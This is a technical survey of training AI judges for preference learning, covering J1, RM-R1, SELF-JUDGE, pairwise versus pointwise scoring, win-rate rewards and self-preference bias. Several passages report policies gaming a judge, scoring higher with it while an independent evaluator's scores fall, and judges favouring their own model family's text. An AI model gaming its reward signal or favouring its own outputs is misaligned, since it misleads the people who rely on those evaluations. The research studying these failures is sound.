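A judge that answers with one token must compare the two responses in a single pass. SELF-JUDGE kept that format even when it trained on written rationales, because generating one token takes little compute. Other researchers have trained judges to write an analysis before giving a verdict. On a mathematics problem, such a judge can work out the answer itself before it compares two solutions. Preference datasets contain many verdicts but few explanations to train on, so most methods let the judge write its own reasoning and check only whether the verdict is right.

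### Pairs with a known better answer

Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) also used no human verdicts in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. They built pairs of responses in which one is worse by design. A language model answers an instruction, then writes a slightly different instruction and answers that one well. If the original asks for the causes of the First World War, the altered version might ask for its consequences, and a good list of consequences is a bad answer to the original.

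The researchers made these pairs from 20,582 instructions that people had given to chatbots. In the first round, the open model Mixtral wrote 15 analyses of each pair, each ending in a verdict. In later rounds, the judge being trained wrote them. The researchers kept one analysis with the right verdict for each pair, dropped the pair if there was none, and fine-tuned Llama-3-70B-Instruct on the analyses they kept. After five rounds, the model's score on RewardBench had risen from 75.4 to 88.3 percent. When the researchers filtered the analyses with human ratings from another dataset instead of the constructed pairs, the score was 85.6 percent.

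The filter is weaker than it looks because there are only two possible verdicts. Even a judge that guessed at random would get at least one of 15 verdicts right on all but about one pair in 33,000. Poor reasoning that happens to end in the right verdict therefore passes into the training data. The judge's agreement with people on MT-Bench conversations also barely changed, from 77.8 to 78.9 percent, perhaps because spotting an answer to the wrong question is easier than comparing two answers to the right one.

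### Rewarding a correct choice in both orders

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, replaced this filtering with reinforcement learning, so that the judge learns from its wrong verdicts too. They used 17,000 pairs built from altered instructions and 5,000 from mathematics problems, where the worse response has a wrong final answer. A training step runs as follows:

1. The judge receives each pair in both orders, as two separate prompts in one batch.
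2. It writes several analyses for each prompt, each ending in a verdict.
3. A right verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Under a stricter rule, the judge earns 1 only if it is right in both orders.
4. GRPO compares the attempts at the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

For the last step, GRPO turns each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

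The mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group, and every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. If six of eight attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that prompt.

The stricter rule is meant to reduce position bias. A judge that always picks the first response earns a reward half the time under the simple rule and never under the strict one. Whitehouse and colleagues measured the effect with an 8-billion-parameter judge on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses to problems with checkable answers. Before training, swapping the order of the responses changed 44.1 percent of verdicts. Training with the simple rule reduced this to 36.8 percent, and training with the strict rule reduced it to 28.7 percent. Accuracy in a single order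 was slightly lower with the strict rule (58.4 percent) than with the simple rule (59.2 percent). The main results for J1 come from the simple rule. Penalising wrong verdicts or rewarding correct formatting did not help overall.

### How much the reasoning adds

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their judge to imitate about 8,700 analyses by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before starting reinforcement learning. They also prompted the judge to solve mathematics and coding tasks itself before evaluating the responses, and to evaluate conversational responses by writing a list of weighted criteria and applying them.

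All three methods improved their starting models:

| Judge and base model | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Evaluator, Llama-3-70B-Instruct | RewardBench | 75.4% | 88.3% |
| J1, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench | 69.5% | 85.7% |
| J1, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | RewardBench | 85.4% | 93.3% |
| J1, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | PPE Correctness | 65.7% | 72.9% |
| J1, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | PPE Preference | 65.9% | 66.3% |
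| RM-R1, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | RewardBench | 85.8% | 91.4% |

PPE Preference consists of human choices between chatbot answers. The larger J1 judge gained only 0.4 points on it, so training seems to have improved the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones much more than its ability to predict which answers people prefer.

The table compares each judge with the same model before training, which mixes the benefit of reasoning with the benefit of practice at judging. Chen, Li and colleagues separated the two by training the same Qwen model on the same data to give only the verdict:

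| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Imitated analyses first, then verdicts only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% |
| Imitated analyses, then reinforcement learning with reasoning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

On RewardBench, learning to give bare verdicts accounts for 5.1 of the 5.6 points gained, and reasoning adds the other 0.5. The advantage of reasoning is larger on RM-Bench (3.7 points), which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors behind a polished style, and on RMB (7.1 points). It averages 3.8 points across the three benchmarks. The comparison also changes the training algorithm, so reasoning may not account for all of this advantage. Still, a judge's RewardBench score alone is weak evidence of whether reasoning helped.

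Judges that write nothing can still be competitive. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek built several judges from Google's Gemma-2-27B. The judge they propose writes principles suited to the prompt, criticises the responses and then scores each from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewards it for giving the best response the highest score. It averaged 69.9 percent over four benchmarks, while a pairwise model with no written output averaged 69.0 and an ordinary reward model 68.6. On PPE Correctness, the ordinary reward model scored 66.7 percent and the proposed judge 59.8.

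Written reasoning also helps because a judge can produce many different analyses of the same responses and combine their scores. Adding up the scores from 32 analyses raised the DeepSeek judge's average to 71.0 percent. The average rose to 72.8 percent when a second model, also built on Gemma-2-27B, first selected the better half of the analyses. Repeated calls to a reward model add nothing because it gives the same score each time.

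Benchmarks may also understate what a judge's reasoning does for the policy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* trained Qwen3 judges, with and without reasoning, to reproduce the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Training made the two kinds of judge much closer in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b, but the policies trained with them were very different. When the judge didn't reason, the policy's scores from that judge kept rising while its scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. When the judge did reason, even with only 4 billion parameters, the policy came to score highly with gpt-oss-120b too.

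The adversarial outputs described earlier are one reason to treat that result with caution. Another is that the same gpt-oss-120b supplied both the reasoning that the judges imitated and the final evaluation, so the judges may have learned to reason like this particular evaluator. Reinforcement learning without access to that reasoning did not work as well. The judges also required as many GPUs as the policy's own training.

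### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Chen, Li and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot lists eleven symptoms without explanation, and the other explains seven. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone praised the first answer as comprehensive and well organised. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy the most weight and chose the second, partly on the grounds that vision loss is not typical of the disease. That reason is doubtful, though the verdict may be right, because sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and vision loss is a known complication.

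Rewarding only the verdict cannot correct such mistakes. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) documents how often judges reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The problem is worse than in mathematics because a judge guessing between two responses is right half the time, while a model that reasons badly about a math problem rarely reaches the right number.

*EnGRICH* (2026) therefore checks the critique as well. One model reads the task and both responses and lists one to five points that a good comparison should address. A second model reads the judge's critique, with the verdict removed, and labels how it deals with each point. The labels yield a numerical score for the reasoning. Hiding the verdict prevents the second model from rewarding critiques just for reaching the right choice. But the list reflects the first model's opinion, which it forms without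 seeing any human critique, so a judge that shares that model's blind spots could still score well.

Checking only the judge's verdict is still attractive when reliable labels are plentiful. *JURIST* (2026) uses this approach to train small judges to compare programs, using GRPO and no examples of reasoning. The judge writes about issues such as running time and unusual inputs before it chooses.

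### Pairwise and pointwise judges

Most of these judges compare two responses, but the same training can produce pointwise scores. The case for scores rests partly on an experiment by Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of chatbot answers, noted which one a judge preferred, and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the other. The rewrite made the answer more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts alone, mistakes included. They then counted how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer:

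| Judge | Pairwise verdict changed | Pointwise verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

Rewriting the responses changed about 35 percent of pairwise verdicts and 9 percent of pointwise ones. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, and larger judges were no more resistant to them. A pairwise judge has to find some difference between two responses, so when they are about equally good, its verdict may depend on tone.

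A second test supports this explanation. Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction, so neither was better on this criterion. The pairwise judges could declare a tie but did so only 2 to 7 percent of the time, while pointwise judges gave equal scores to 85 to 93 percent of the pairs.

However, a judge whose scores seldom move will resist superficial changes but may also miss real ones. Tripathi and colleagues partly address this by testing judges on pairs in which one response broke some of the instructions. The judges usually identified the better response in both formats. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, while pointwise accuracy held steady. This is good evidence for using pointwise scores to check clear rules such as formatting, but weaker evidence for using them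 to judge things like essay quality.

None of these judges wrote out any reasoning, because the researchers read the verdicts from token probabilities. It is therefore an open question whether reasoning would make pairwise verdicts harder to sway, and Tripathi and colleagues leave it for later work.

Whitehouse and colleagues did compare the formats in judges that reason. They trained a pointwise version of J1 on the same pairs, rewarding it when the better response got the higher score. Pointwise scores avoid position bias but can tie. The last column of this table counts half of the undecided pairs as right, as if a coin had settled them:

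| Judge, on PPE Correctness | Right in both orders | Order changes the verdict, or tied scores | Right if a coin settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, pairwise with strict reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| 8B, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| 70B, pairwise | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.2% |
| 70B, pointwise | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

The pointwise judges do clearly better on the measure that Whitehouse and colleagues emphasise, shown in the first column. Their lead disappears when both formats treat undecided pairs the same way. If one discards the undecided pairs instead, the larger pairwise judge is right on 78 percent of the rest and the pointwise one on 75 percent. The pairwise judge is slightly more accurate when it is consistent, but it is consistent less often. That may be worthwhile for DPO, which can skip doubtful pairs. Both formats need two calls per pair, since a pairwise judge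 must see both orders and a pointwise judge must score both responses.

*FairJudge* (2026) trains one judge to both score and compare the same responses, and rewards it when the scores and the comparison agree. This is meant to make the choice between the two formats matter less, but a judge could also earn the reward by making the same mistake in both.

### Win rates as rewards

DPO needs only pairs, but GRPO needs a reward for each of several responses, and the most obvious way to get one is to have a judge score each response separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *ArenaRL* that these pointwise scores work poorly once a policy is good at open-ended tasks such as planning a trip. The policy's responses become similar, and the judge scores nearly all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's score for the same response can then vary randomly by as much as the scores of different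 responses differ.

Suppose a policy writes four travel plans, A to D, and the judge scores them 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which is only 0.007, so the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This pushes the policy towards A and away from D as hard as if the scores had been 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. If the judge scored the plans again and gave A 0.02 less and D 0.02 more, GRPO would push the policy towards D and away from A.

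One alternative is to compare every plan with every other and use each plan's win rate as its reward. For $N$ responses, the win rate is

$$R_i = \frac{\text{number of the other responses that response } i \text{ beats}}{N-1}$$

Four plans make six pairs, or twelve calls if the judge sees both orders. Suppose A wins all its comparisons, B loses only to A, and C beats only D:

| Plan | Beats | Win rate | Advantage |
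|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| B | C, D | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| C | D | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | none | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Inconsistent verdicts do limited damage. If A still beats the other three plans, but B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, then B, C and D each have a win rate of 0.33. A gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, which is sensible when the judge can't rank the other three.

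Win rates ignore how close each comparison was. Any consistent ranking of four responses yields the same four advantages, whether the responses are nearly identical or very different. If the judge seldom declares ties, as Tripathi and colleagues found, GRPO will treat one response as much better than another even when they are equally good. The method therefore helps only if the judge orders similar responses more reliably by comparing them directly than by scoring them separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume it does, based on earlier work in decision theory.

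Comparing every pair also takes many judge calls. *Focal Reward* (2026) uses a separate judge, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to compare every pair in both orders and score both responses on each rubric item. With eight responses, this takes 56 calls per prompt, while pointwise scoring takes eight.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues reduce the cost with an anchor, a response that the policy writes by always choosing its most likely next token. The judge compares each of the other responses with the anchor and scores both. The idea resembles RSO's baseline, except that RSO used a random response. If B is the anchor, the comparisons might come out like this:

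| Comparison | Other plan's score | Anchor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A with B | 9 | 6 |
| C with B | 5 | 7 |
| D with B | 5 | 8 |

The anchor, B, averages 7, so it ranks second, behind A with 9 and ahead of C and D, which tie with 5. This took three comparisons instead of six, but C and D were never compared with each other.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues separate such responses with a knockout tournament seeded by the anchor scores. A meets D, B meets C, and the winners play a final. Seeding keeps the strongest responses apart in the early rounds. Responses are ranked by how far they get, and average scores from earlier matches break ties between those eliminated in the same round. The whole procedure takes $2(N-1)$ comparisons. With four responses, that is six, the same as comparing every pair, but with 16 it is 30 instead of 120.

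The seeded knockout reportedly gives nearly the same advantages as the full set of comparisons, so it saves calls to the judge without changing the judge's ranking much. This result doesn't establish that the ranking is right, because the standard was the same judge's full set of comparisons.

Other methods keep less or more of the information in the verdicts. *Writing-Zero* (2025), which uses a reasoning pairwise judge to train a policy to write in Chinese, compares each response with one randomly chosen reference and gives it a positive or negative advantage. This takes little compute, but two winning responses get the same reward however much they differ. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) adds up results from knockout brackets and uses the win rate over all pairs as a baseline. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a version that counts a tie as half a win, and another that keeps only the order of the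 win rates.

### Pairwise judges in developers' own training

Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes a self-judging policy. On prompts without a checkable answer, the model acts as its own critic and compares its responses in pairs, following written rubrics. Moonshot also keeps training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, which gives the critic's judgments a standard outside the model. DeepSeek-V3 also gave itself feedback on open-ended questions.

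Research papers from the same companies are weaker evidence of how those companies train their products. Meta researchers developed J1 and Alibaba researchers developed ArenaRL, but the companies may not have used these methods to train any released model. Liu, Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek list using their judge in reinforcement learning as future work.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how well a self-judging policy's verdicts matched those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5, during training. The policy fixes software bugs, and tests check whether each fix works. When two attempts both pass, the tests can't rank them, so the policy judges for itself which shows better debugging. Every ten training steps, the researchers compared 200 of its verdicts with Kimi K2.5's. Agreement was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 on macro F1, a measure on which 1 is perfect and guessing between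 two equally common verdicts would give about 0.5. Late in training, agreement fell somewhat, although the policy continued to get better at fixing bugs.

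## What sharing one model between policy and judge saves and costs

Lee and colleagues contrast SELF-JUDGE with four earlier methods, ILF, SLiC-HF, RSO and OAIF, which they say all "focus on utilizing a separate evaluator and do not address self-improvement". The claim about separate evaluators is mostly right. Whether the claim about self-improvement is right depends on how one defines the term, and SELF-JUDGE is closer to the earlier methods in this respect than the contrast suggests.

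### Three questions about each judge

A judge is separate if its verdicts come from different weights than the policy's. For self-improvement, it matters just as much where the judge learned what people prefer and whether it changes while the policy trains.

| Method | Whose weights judge | Where the judge's preferences come from | Does the judge change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | FeedME, which also wrote the rewrites; the policy is GPT-3 | OpenAI's instruction tuning, plus a person's feedback in each prompt | No |
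| SLiC-HF | T5-XXL, for a T5 policy | Human comparisons | No |
| RSO | T5-XXL, for a T5 policy | Human comparisons | No |
| OAIF | Usually PaLM 2-L, for a PaLM 2-XS policy | Google's earlier training, plus instructions in the prompt | No |
| Self-Rewarding | The current policy | 1,630 judging examples built from human rankings | Yes, after each round |
| SELF-JUDGE | A frozen copy of the starting policy | Human comparisons or GPT-4's ratings | Not in the main version |

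SLiC-HF and RSO clearly use separate judges, as do OAIF's main runs. ILF is a mixed case, because FeedME judged its own rewrites while GPT-3 was the policy. Scheurer and colleagues took the judge's modest success as a sign that a language model can evaluate its own output "to some extent". In a borderline OAIF experiment, Guo and colleagues had PaLM 2-XS judge a policy they had fine-tuned from the same model. They also call letting the policy judge itself promising, because comparing responses and writing them are distinct tasks.

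SELF-JUDGE, SLiC-HF's sample-and-rank variant, RSO and OAIF are all self-improving in the sense that the policy learns from its own responses. None of them meets a stricter definition, under which a model must get better without an outside source of preferences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that SELF-JUDGE is unusable without human comparisons or a strong teacher model. They consider this a disadvantage compared with Self-Rewarding, although Self-Rewarding's judging examples also came from human rankings.

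SELF-JUDGE and RSO have much the same entries in the last two columns. Both judges are trained on outside labels and then stay fixed. SELF-JUDGE differs in that one model learns both jobs and the judge evaluates fresh samples, though a separate judge could also evaluate fresh samples. Self-Rewarding is the only one of the six methods whose judge changes in its main version, but it adds no new information about human preferences after the initial fine-tuning.

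### What the judging costs

The table below counts judge calls and the weights in memory while the policy trains, where $p$ is the size of the policy.

| Method | Judge calls per prompt | Calls in an example run | Weights in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILF | 25 | 125,000 for 5,000 posts | $p$ |
| SLiC-HF | 7 | 819,000 for 117,000 posts | $p$ |
| RSO | 67 | 7.8 million for 117,000 posts | $p$ or $2p$ |
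| OAIF | 2 | 512,000 for 2,000 steps | $2p$ plus the judge |
| SELF-JUDGE | 2 | 512,000 for as many pairs | $2p$ |
| Self-Rewarding | 12 | at least 131,000 for 10,906 pairs | $2p$ |

ILF uses 25 calls to produce one training example, SLiC-HF uses seven calls to produce seven pairs, and RSO uses 67 calls to produce four pairs. OAIF runs for 2,000 steps with 128 prompts each and judges every pair in both orders, which takes 512,000 calls. Guo and colleagues remark that no individual user could supply that much feedback.

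Judge calls vary widely in compute, which grows roughly in proportion to the judge's size and the amount of text. A call to SLiC-HF's 11-billion-parameter judge takes about 14 times as much compute as one to a model the size of its 770-million-parameter policy. A Self-Rewarding judge writes up to 100 words of justification per call, or as many as 1,200 words per prompt, while a SELF-JUDGE judge needs only two tokens. Lee and colleagues say Self-Rewarding trains in rounds because this judging takes so much compute. RSO makes by far the most calls in the table, yet they add little to its training time. Liu and colleagues explain that the judge outputs one token per call, many machines can work in parallel, and each prompt needs judging only once even if the policy trains on it several times.

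Sharing one model saves memory, but only compared with a separate judge that has to run during training. The judges in SLiC-HF and RSO run before training, so they take up no memory during it. Sharing doesn't reduce the number of calls, since OAIF and SELF-JUDGE both need two per pair.

Published memory counts differ because they don't all include the same models. Lee and colleagues count $3p$ for RLHF, covering the policy, the reference model and the reward model, while Zhao and colleagues count $4p$ because they add a value model of the same size. For RSO, Lee and colleagues count $2p$, whereas Liu and colleagues say that it needs only the policy during training. Both RSO counts are defensible, because with a fixed set of pairs one can compute the reference model's probabilities in advance. This is impossible with fresh samples, so SELF-JUDGE has to keep the reference model loaded anyway,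 and its judge takes no extra memory.

For a policy of 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, $p$ is 14 gigabytes, so SELF-JUDGE needs 28 gigabytes for weights. The same training needs 42 gigabytes with a separate 7-billion-parameter judge and 168 with a 70-billion-parameter judge. Gradients and optimiser state add to these totals, but only for the policy. If a team would otherwise run the judge on other machines or pay for access to someone else's model, sharing one model saves money rather than memory on the training machines.

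### Arguments for one model and for two

With a shared model, a team doesn't have to train a second one. SELF-JUDGE trains one model to do both jobs in a single fine-tuning run, and the finished policy can also pick the best of its own responses for a user. The argument for sharing is weaker when a team can prompt an existing model to judge, as OAIF does, because the team then has no judge to train. The combined run may also make the policy worse at the start.

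A shared judge gets better when developers move to a larger policy, as Lee and colleagues found with 13 billion parameters. But the judge is frozen during a training run, while the policy's responses improve. Guo and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that good responses are harder to tell apart than poor ones. The judge's accuracy may therefore fall on the pairs it has to decide, even if it holds steady on old test pairs.

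The clearest argument for a separate judge is that it can be larger than the policy, and OAIF did much better with a judge larger than its policy. This argument doesn't apply to a team whose policy is already the strongest model it can use. A larger model also isn't guaranteed to be a good judge, as the larger reward model in the Meta-Rewarding experiments showed.

Only a separate judge lets developers replace the judge with a better model without changing the policy. They can change the judging criteria without retraining if the judge is prompted, even when it shares weights with the policy. SELF-JUDGE's judge, for example, can switch from helpfulness to honesty with a different template, provided it learned both during training. The separate judges of SLiC-HF and RSO would need retraining to apply new criteria.

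It is harder to say whether a separate judge's mistakes are less tied to the policy's. Most of the recent evidence concerns this question.

### When a model judges its own writing

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. In *UDA* (2025), several large models judged the same answers to Arena-Hard questions, including their own. Some rated their own answers up to 90 percent higher than the other judges did, while others rated theirs up to 38 percent lower. On a second dataset the range was narrower, from −21 to +56 percent.

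A judge that rates its own answers highly may be right, if its answers are the best ones. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to distinguish deserved preference from bias. Some researchers did this with tasks whose answers can be checked. Others adjusted for the quality of the responses and still found that judges favoured models from their own family.

Most of these tests compare a judge's text with text from other models, but in self-judged training the compared texts come from one model. The policy writes both responses in SELF-JUDGE and Self-Rewarding, and FeedME wrote all five rewrites in ILF. If a judge adds the same bonus to everything in its own style, the bonus cancels, just as a constant position bias cancels in RSO's rewards. A large self-preference score on Arena-Hard therefore doesn't by itself mean that a model will train itself badly.

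The bonus does not cancel if it depends on how typical a response is. *Who Judges Matters* cites work by Wataoka and colleagues (2024) that connects self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text. A judge that likes probable text would lean towards the more predictable of two responses, even when the same model wrote both. A simple way to write this down is

$$\ell = (q_1 - q_2) + \kappa\,\big[\log \pi_J(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_J(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

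where $\ell$ is the judge's log-odds for the first response, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the true qualities on the same scale, $\pi_J$ is the probability of a response under the judge's own weights, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the lean. Suppose the second response is better by 0.5, but the first has a log-probability 10 higher. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the log-odds are $-0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5$, so the judge gives the worse response a probability of 0.62.

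DPO then makes that response more probable. If the judge uses the policy's current weights, the second term grows and the same mistake becomes more likely. A frozen copy also makes the mistake, but its bias stays fixed. A separate judge favours text that is probable under its own weights, which may or may not be the text the policy favours. This model is only an illustration, and the frozen judge's advantage in SELF-JUDGE is too small to test it.

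Ordinary self-preference is a more direct problem when the judge compares the policy's response with one from another source, because a judge that favours its own style could raise the policy's reward for style alone. Lee and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their unsuccessful RLHF runs, where the other response was the human-preferred one.

### Separate judges from the same family

Lee and colleagues describe four methods as using a separate evaluator, and each took its judge and policy from a single model family (GPT-3, T5 or PaLM 2). When Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained policies with 11 billion parameters, the policy and the judge both started as T5-XXL but ended with different weights.

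In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied judges that overrate a student model because it learned from data written by a model related to the judge. They call this effect preference leakage and distinguish three relationships: the judge and the data generator are the same model, one descends from the other, or both belong to the same family.

Their main experiment tested the closest relationship. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the pretrained versions so that earlier instruction tuning would not interfere. Finally, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama judged the fine-tuned models against each other.

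A student's leakage score is the percentage by which its win rate under the related judge exceeds the average of its win rates under the two judges. If a student wins 60 percent of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40 percent with the other teacher, the average is 50 and the score is $(60-50)/50 = 20$ percent. The published figure is the mean of the scores for the two students in a pair.

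| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

These effects are large. If two students are evenly matched, a score of 28 percent means that each wins 64 percent of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 36 percent when the other student's teacher does.

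The last row is puzzling. Perhaps neither GPT-4o nor Llama 3.3 favoured its own student, or perhaps the two have the same preferences, so that each favoured both students equally. The score can't distinguish these cases because it only measures disagreement between the two judges. If the second explanation is right, choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence. The score also doesn't show which judge is at fault when they disagree, and both rows with large scores include Gemini.

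Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data and with the closeness of the relationship. Leakage affected subjective questions most. Small student models showed more of it than large ones, possibly because they mainly pick up surface features such as format.

The numbers from this experiment can't be applied to OAIF, because the students copied whole responses, whereas an OAIF policy learns only from verdicts on its own text. The warning about evaluation is still relevant. Guo and colleagues checked the win rates from Gemini Pro's judgments by repeating the evaluation with PaLM 2-L, and got the same pattern. But PaLM 2-L was also the judge used to train the policy, so its agreement adds little support for those win rates.

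This kind of problem can also arise without a shared developer. *Who Judges Matters* cites 2025 research in which judges favoured models that behave like them, and a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues which found that judges favoured models from their own family even when following rubrics.

A second judge is a poorer check on the first when their errors are correlated, even if each judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 27 percent of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 7 percent of pairs, so the second judge repeats about a quarter of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 17 percent of pairs, and the second judge repeats almost two-thirds of the first one's mistakes.

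The RSO experiments give a rough measurement of this. Liu and colleagues graded the same policies with three graders, each having less in common with the training judge than the one before. The table shows how much the win rate over reference responses rose when they replaced human-labelled pairs with RSO pairs, using the DPO loss and the small policy.

| Grader | What it shares with the training judge | Summaries | Dialogue |
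|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | It is the training judge | +8.0 points | +35.3 points |
| PaLM 2-S, fine-tuned | The human comparisons | +6.1 points | +23.0 points |
| PaLM 2-L, prompted | Neither the base model nor the fine-tuning | +4.1 points | +17.0 points |

PaLM 2-L, the grader least related to the training judge, showed only about half of the improvement measured by the training judge. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since a win under PaLM 2-L counted only when its average verdict was clear enough. But the order of the graders by measured improvement is the same on both tasks, and converting the win rates to log-odds doesn't change it. The fine-tuned PaLM 2-S was a different model from the training judge and more accurate on summaries (76.07 against 73.23 percent), yet it still showed more of the gain than PaLM 2-L did. One would expect this if the shared human comparisons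 had given it some of the training judge's biases.

### Many rounds with one judge

Over-optimisation can happen with either kind of judge. Liu and colleagues saw a mild case when they applied their Reddit judge to news articles. With SLiC's original loss, replacing human-labelled Reddit pairs with judge-labelled news pairs raised the win rate measured by the training judge from 64.18 to 67.16 percent, while the win rate measured by PaLM 2-L fell from 33.63 to 33.21 percent. The fall is too small to be meaningful, but the three-point gain appeared only under the training judge.

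Scheurer and colleagues looked for a related warning sign in ILF by measuring how far GPT-3 had moved from its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler divergence was larger after training on the chosen rewrites than after training on human summaries. Earlier research had linked large shifts of this kind to undesirable behaviour in models trained on comparisons. It is unclear whether the same is true of training on written feedback, and the larger shift may equally be part of why ILF worked.

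Training in rounds, as Self-Rewarding does, makes over-optimisation easier. Assume that the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward $r$, that the judge stays the same, and that each round of DPO reaches its optimum. The first round turns the starting policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second round uses $\pi_1$ as its reference model, so it gives

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

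and after $K$ rounds the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{Kr/\beta}$. One round with the penalty $\beta/K$ would have led to the same place. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ are equivalent to one round at 0.033. The extra rounds bring in no information about what people want. They only allow the policy to move further towards what the judge likes, which is good as long as the judge is right.

The derivation fits the general pattern of results, although real training stops well short of the optimum and the judge in Self-Rewarding changes a little between rounds. Gains shrank when Lee and colleagues repeated SELF-JUDGE, and ordinary self-rewarding almost stopped improving in the fourth round of the Meta-Rewarding experiments. One flat round could be chance, and these runs are too short to show whether performance eventually falls.

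A self-judging policy can also run out of useful pairs. Self-Rewarding needs two responses with different scores, and the Meta-Rewarding judge drifted towards giving almost everything top marks. If a judge gives the top mark to half of all responses, independently, four responses to a prompt will all get it 6 percent of the time, leaving no usable pair. If it gives the top mark to 90 percent, this happens 66 percent of the time. Averaging several scores per response reduces ties. A pairwise judge avoids almost all ties, but some of its verdicts may then be little better than chance.

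Updating a judge with new outside information does more to help it catch the policy's newest faults than giving it separate weights. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the judge began as the same model as the policy, and training against it worked far better after they fine-tuned it on an expert model's assessments of the policy's latest outputs. A separate judge that never got such updates would also miss the policy's newest faults, unless it could already recognise them.

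### A self-judge and a separate judge of equal size

A test of sharing alone would change only whether the policy starts from the judge's weights, keeping the judge's size, its training data and the source of the responses the same. Two runs by Lee and colleagues come fairly close. Their RSO baseline trained an ordinary SFT model with a separate judge, while their off-policy version of SELF-JUDGE started the policy from the judge itself. In both runs, the starting model generated the responses, and the policy and judge were versions of Llama-2-7B.

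| | RSO, separate judge | Off-policy self-judging |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval before preference training | 24.75% | 20.26% |
| AlpacaEval after | 34.27% | 32.03% |
| VicunaEval after | 64.38% | 64.38% |
| MT-Bench after | 4.42 | 4.59 |

The self-judging policy and RSO performed about the same. On AlpacaEval, the self-judging policy started 4.5 points behind RSO and finished 2.2 points behind. It tied on VicunaEval and did slightly better on MT-Bench. The comparison isn't exact, because RSO also selected its responses by score, but it gives no sign that sharing weights helped or did much harm. SELF-JUDGE led RSO by ten points on AlpacaEval only when the policy trained on fresh samples.

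RLHF was the only baseline that combined fresh samples with a separate evaluator the same size as the policy. It did much worse than SELF-JUDGE, but it also used PPO and a reward model instead of DPO and a pairwise judge, so sharing one model may not explain the gap.

A more informative run would start from the ordinary SFT model and use DPO on fresh samples, with the same pairwise judge loaded as a third model. It would need 42 gigabytes for weights instead of 28, and the policy would begin 4.5 points higher on AlpacaEval. If the policy finished well above SELF-JUDGE's 44.88 percent, SELF-JUDGE would be saving memory by giving up policy quality.
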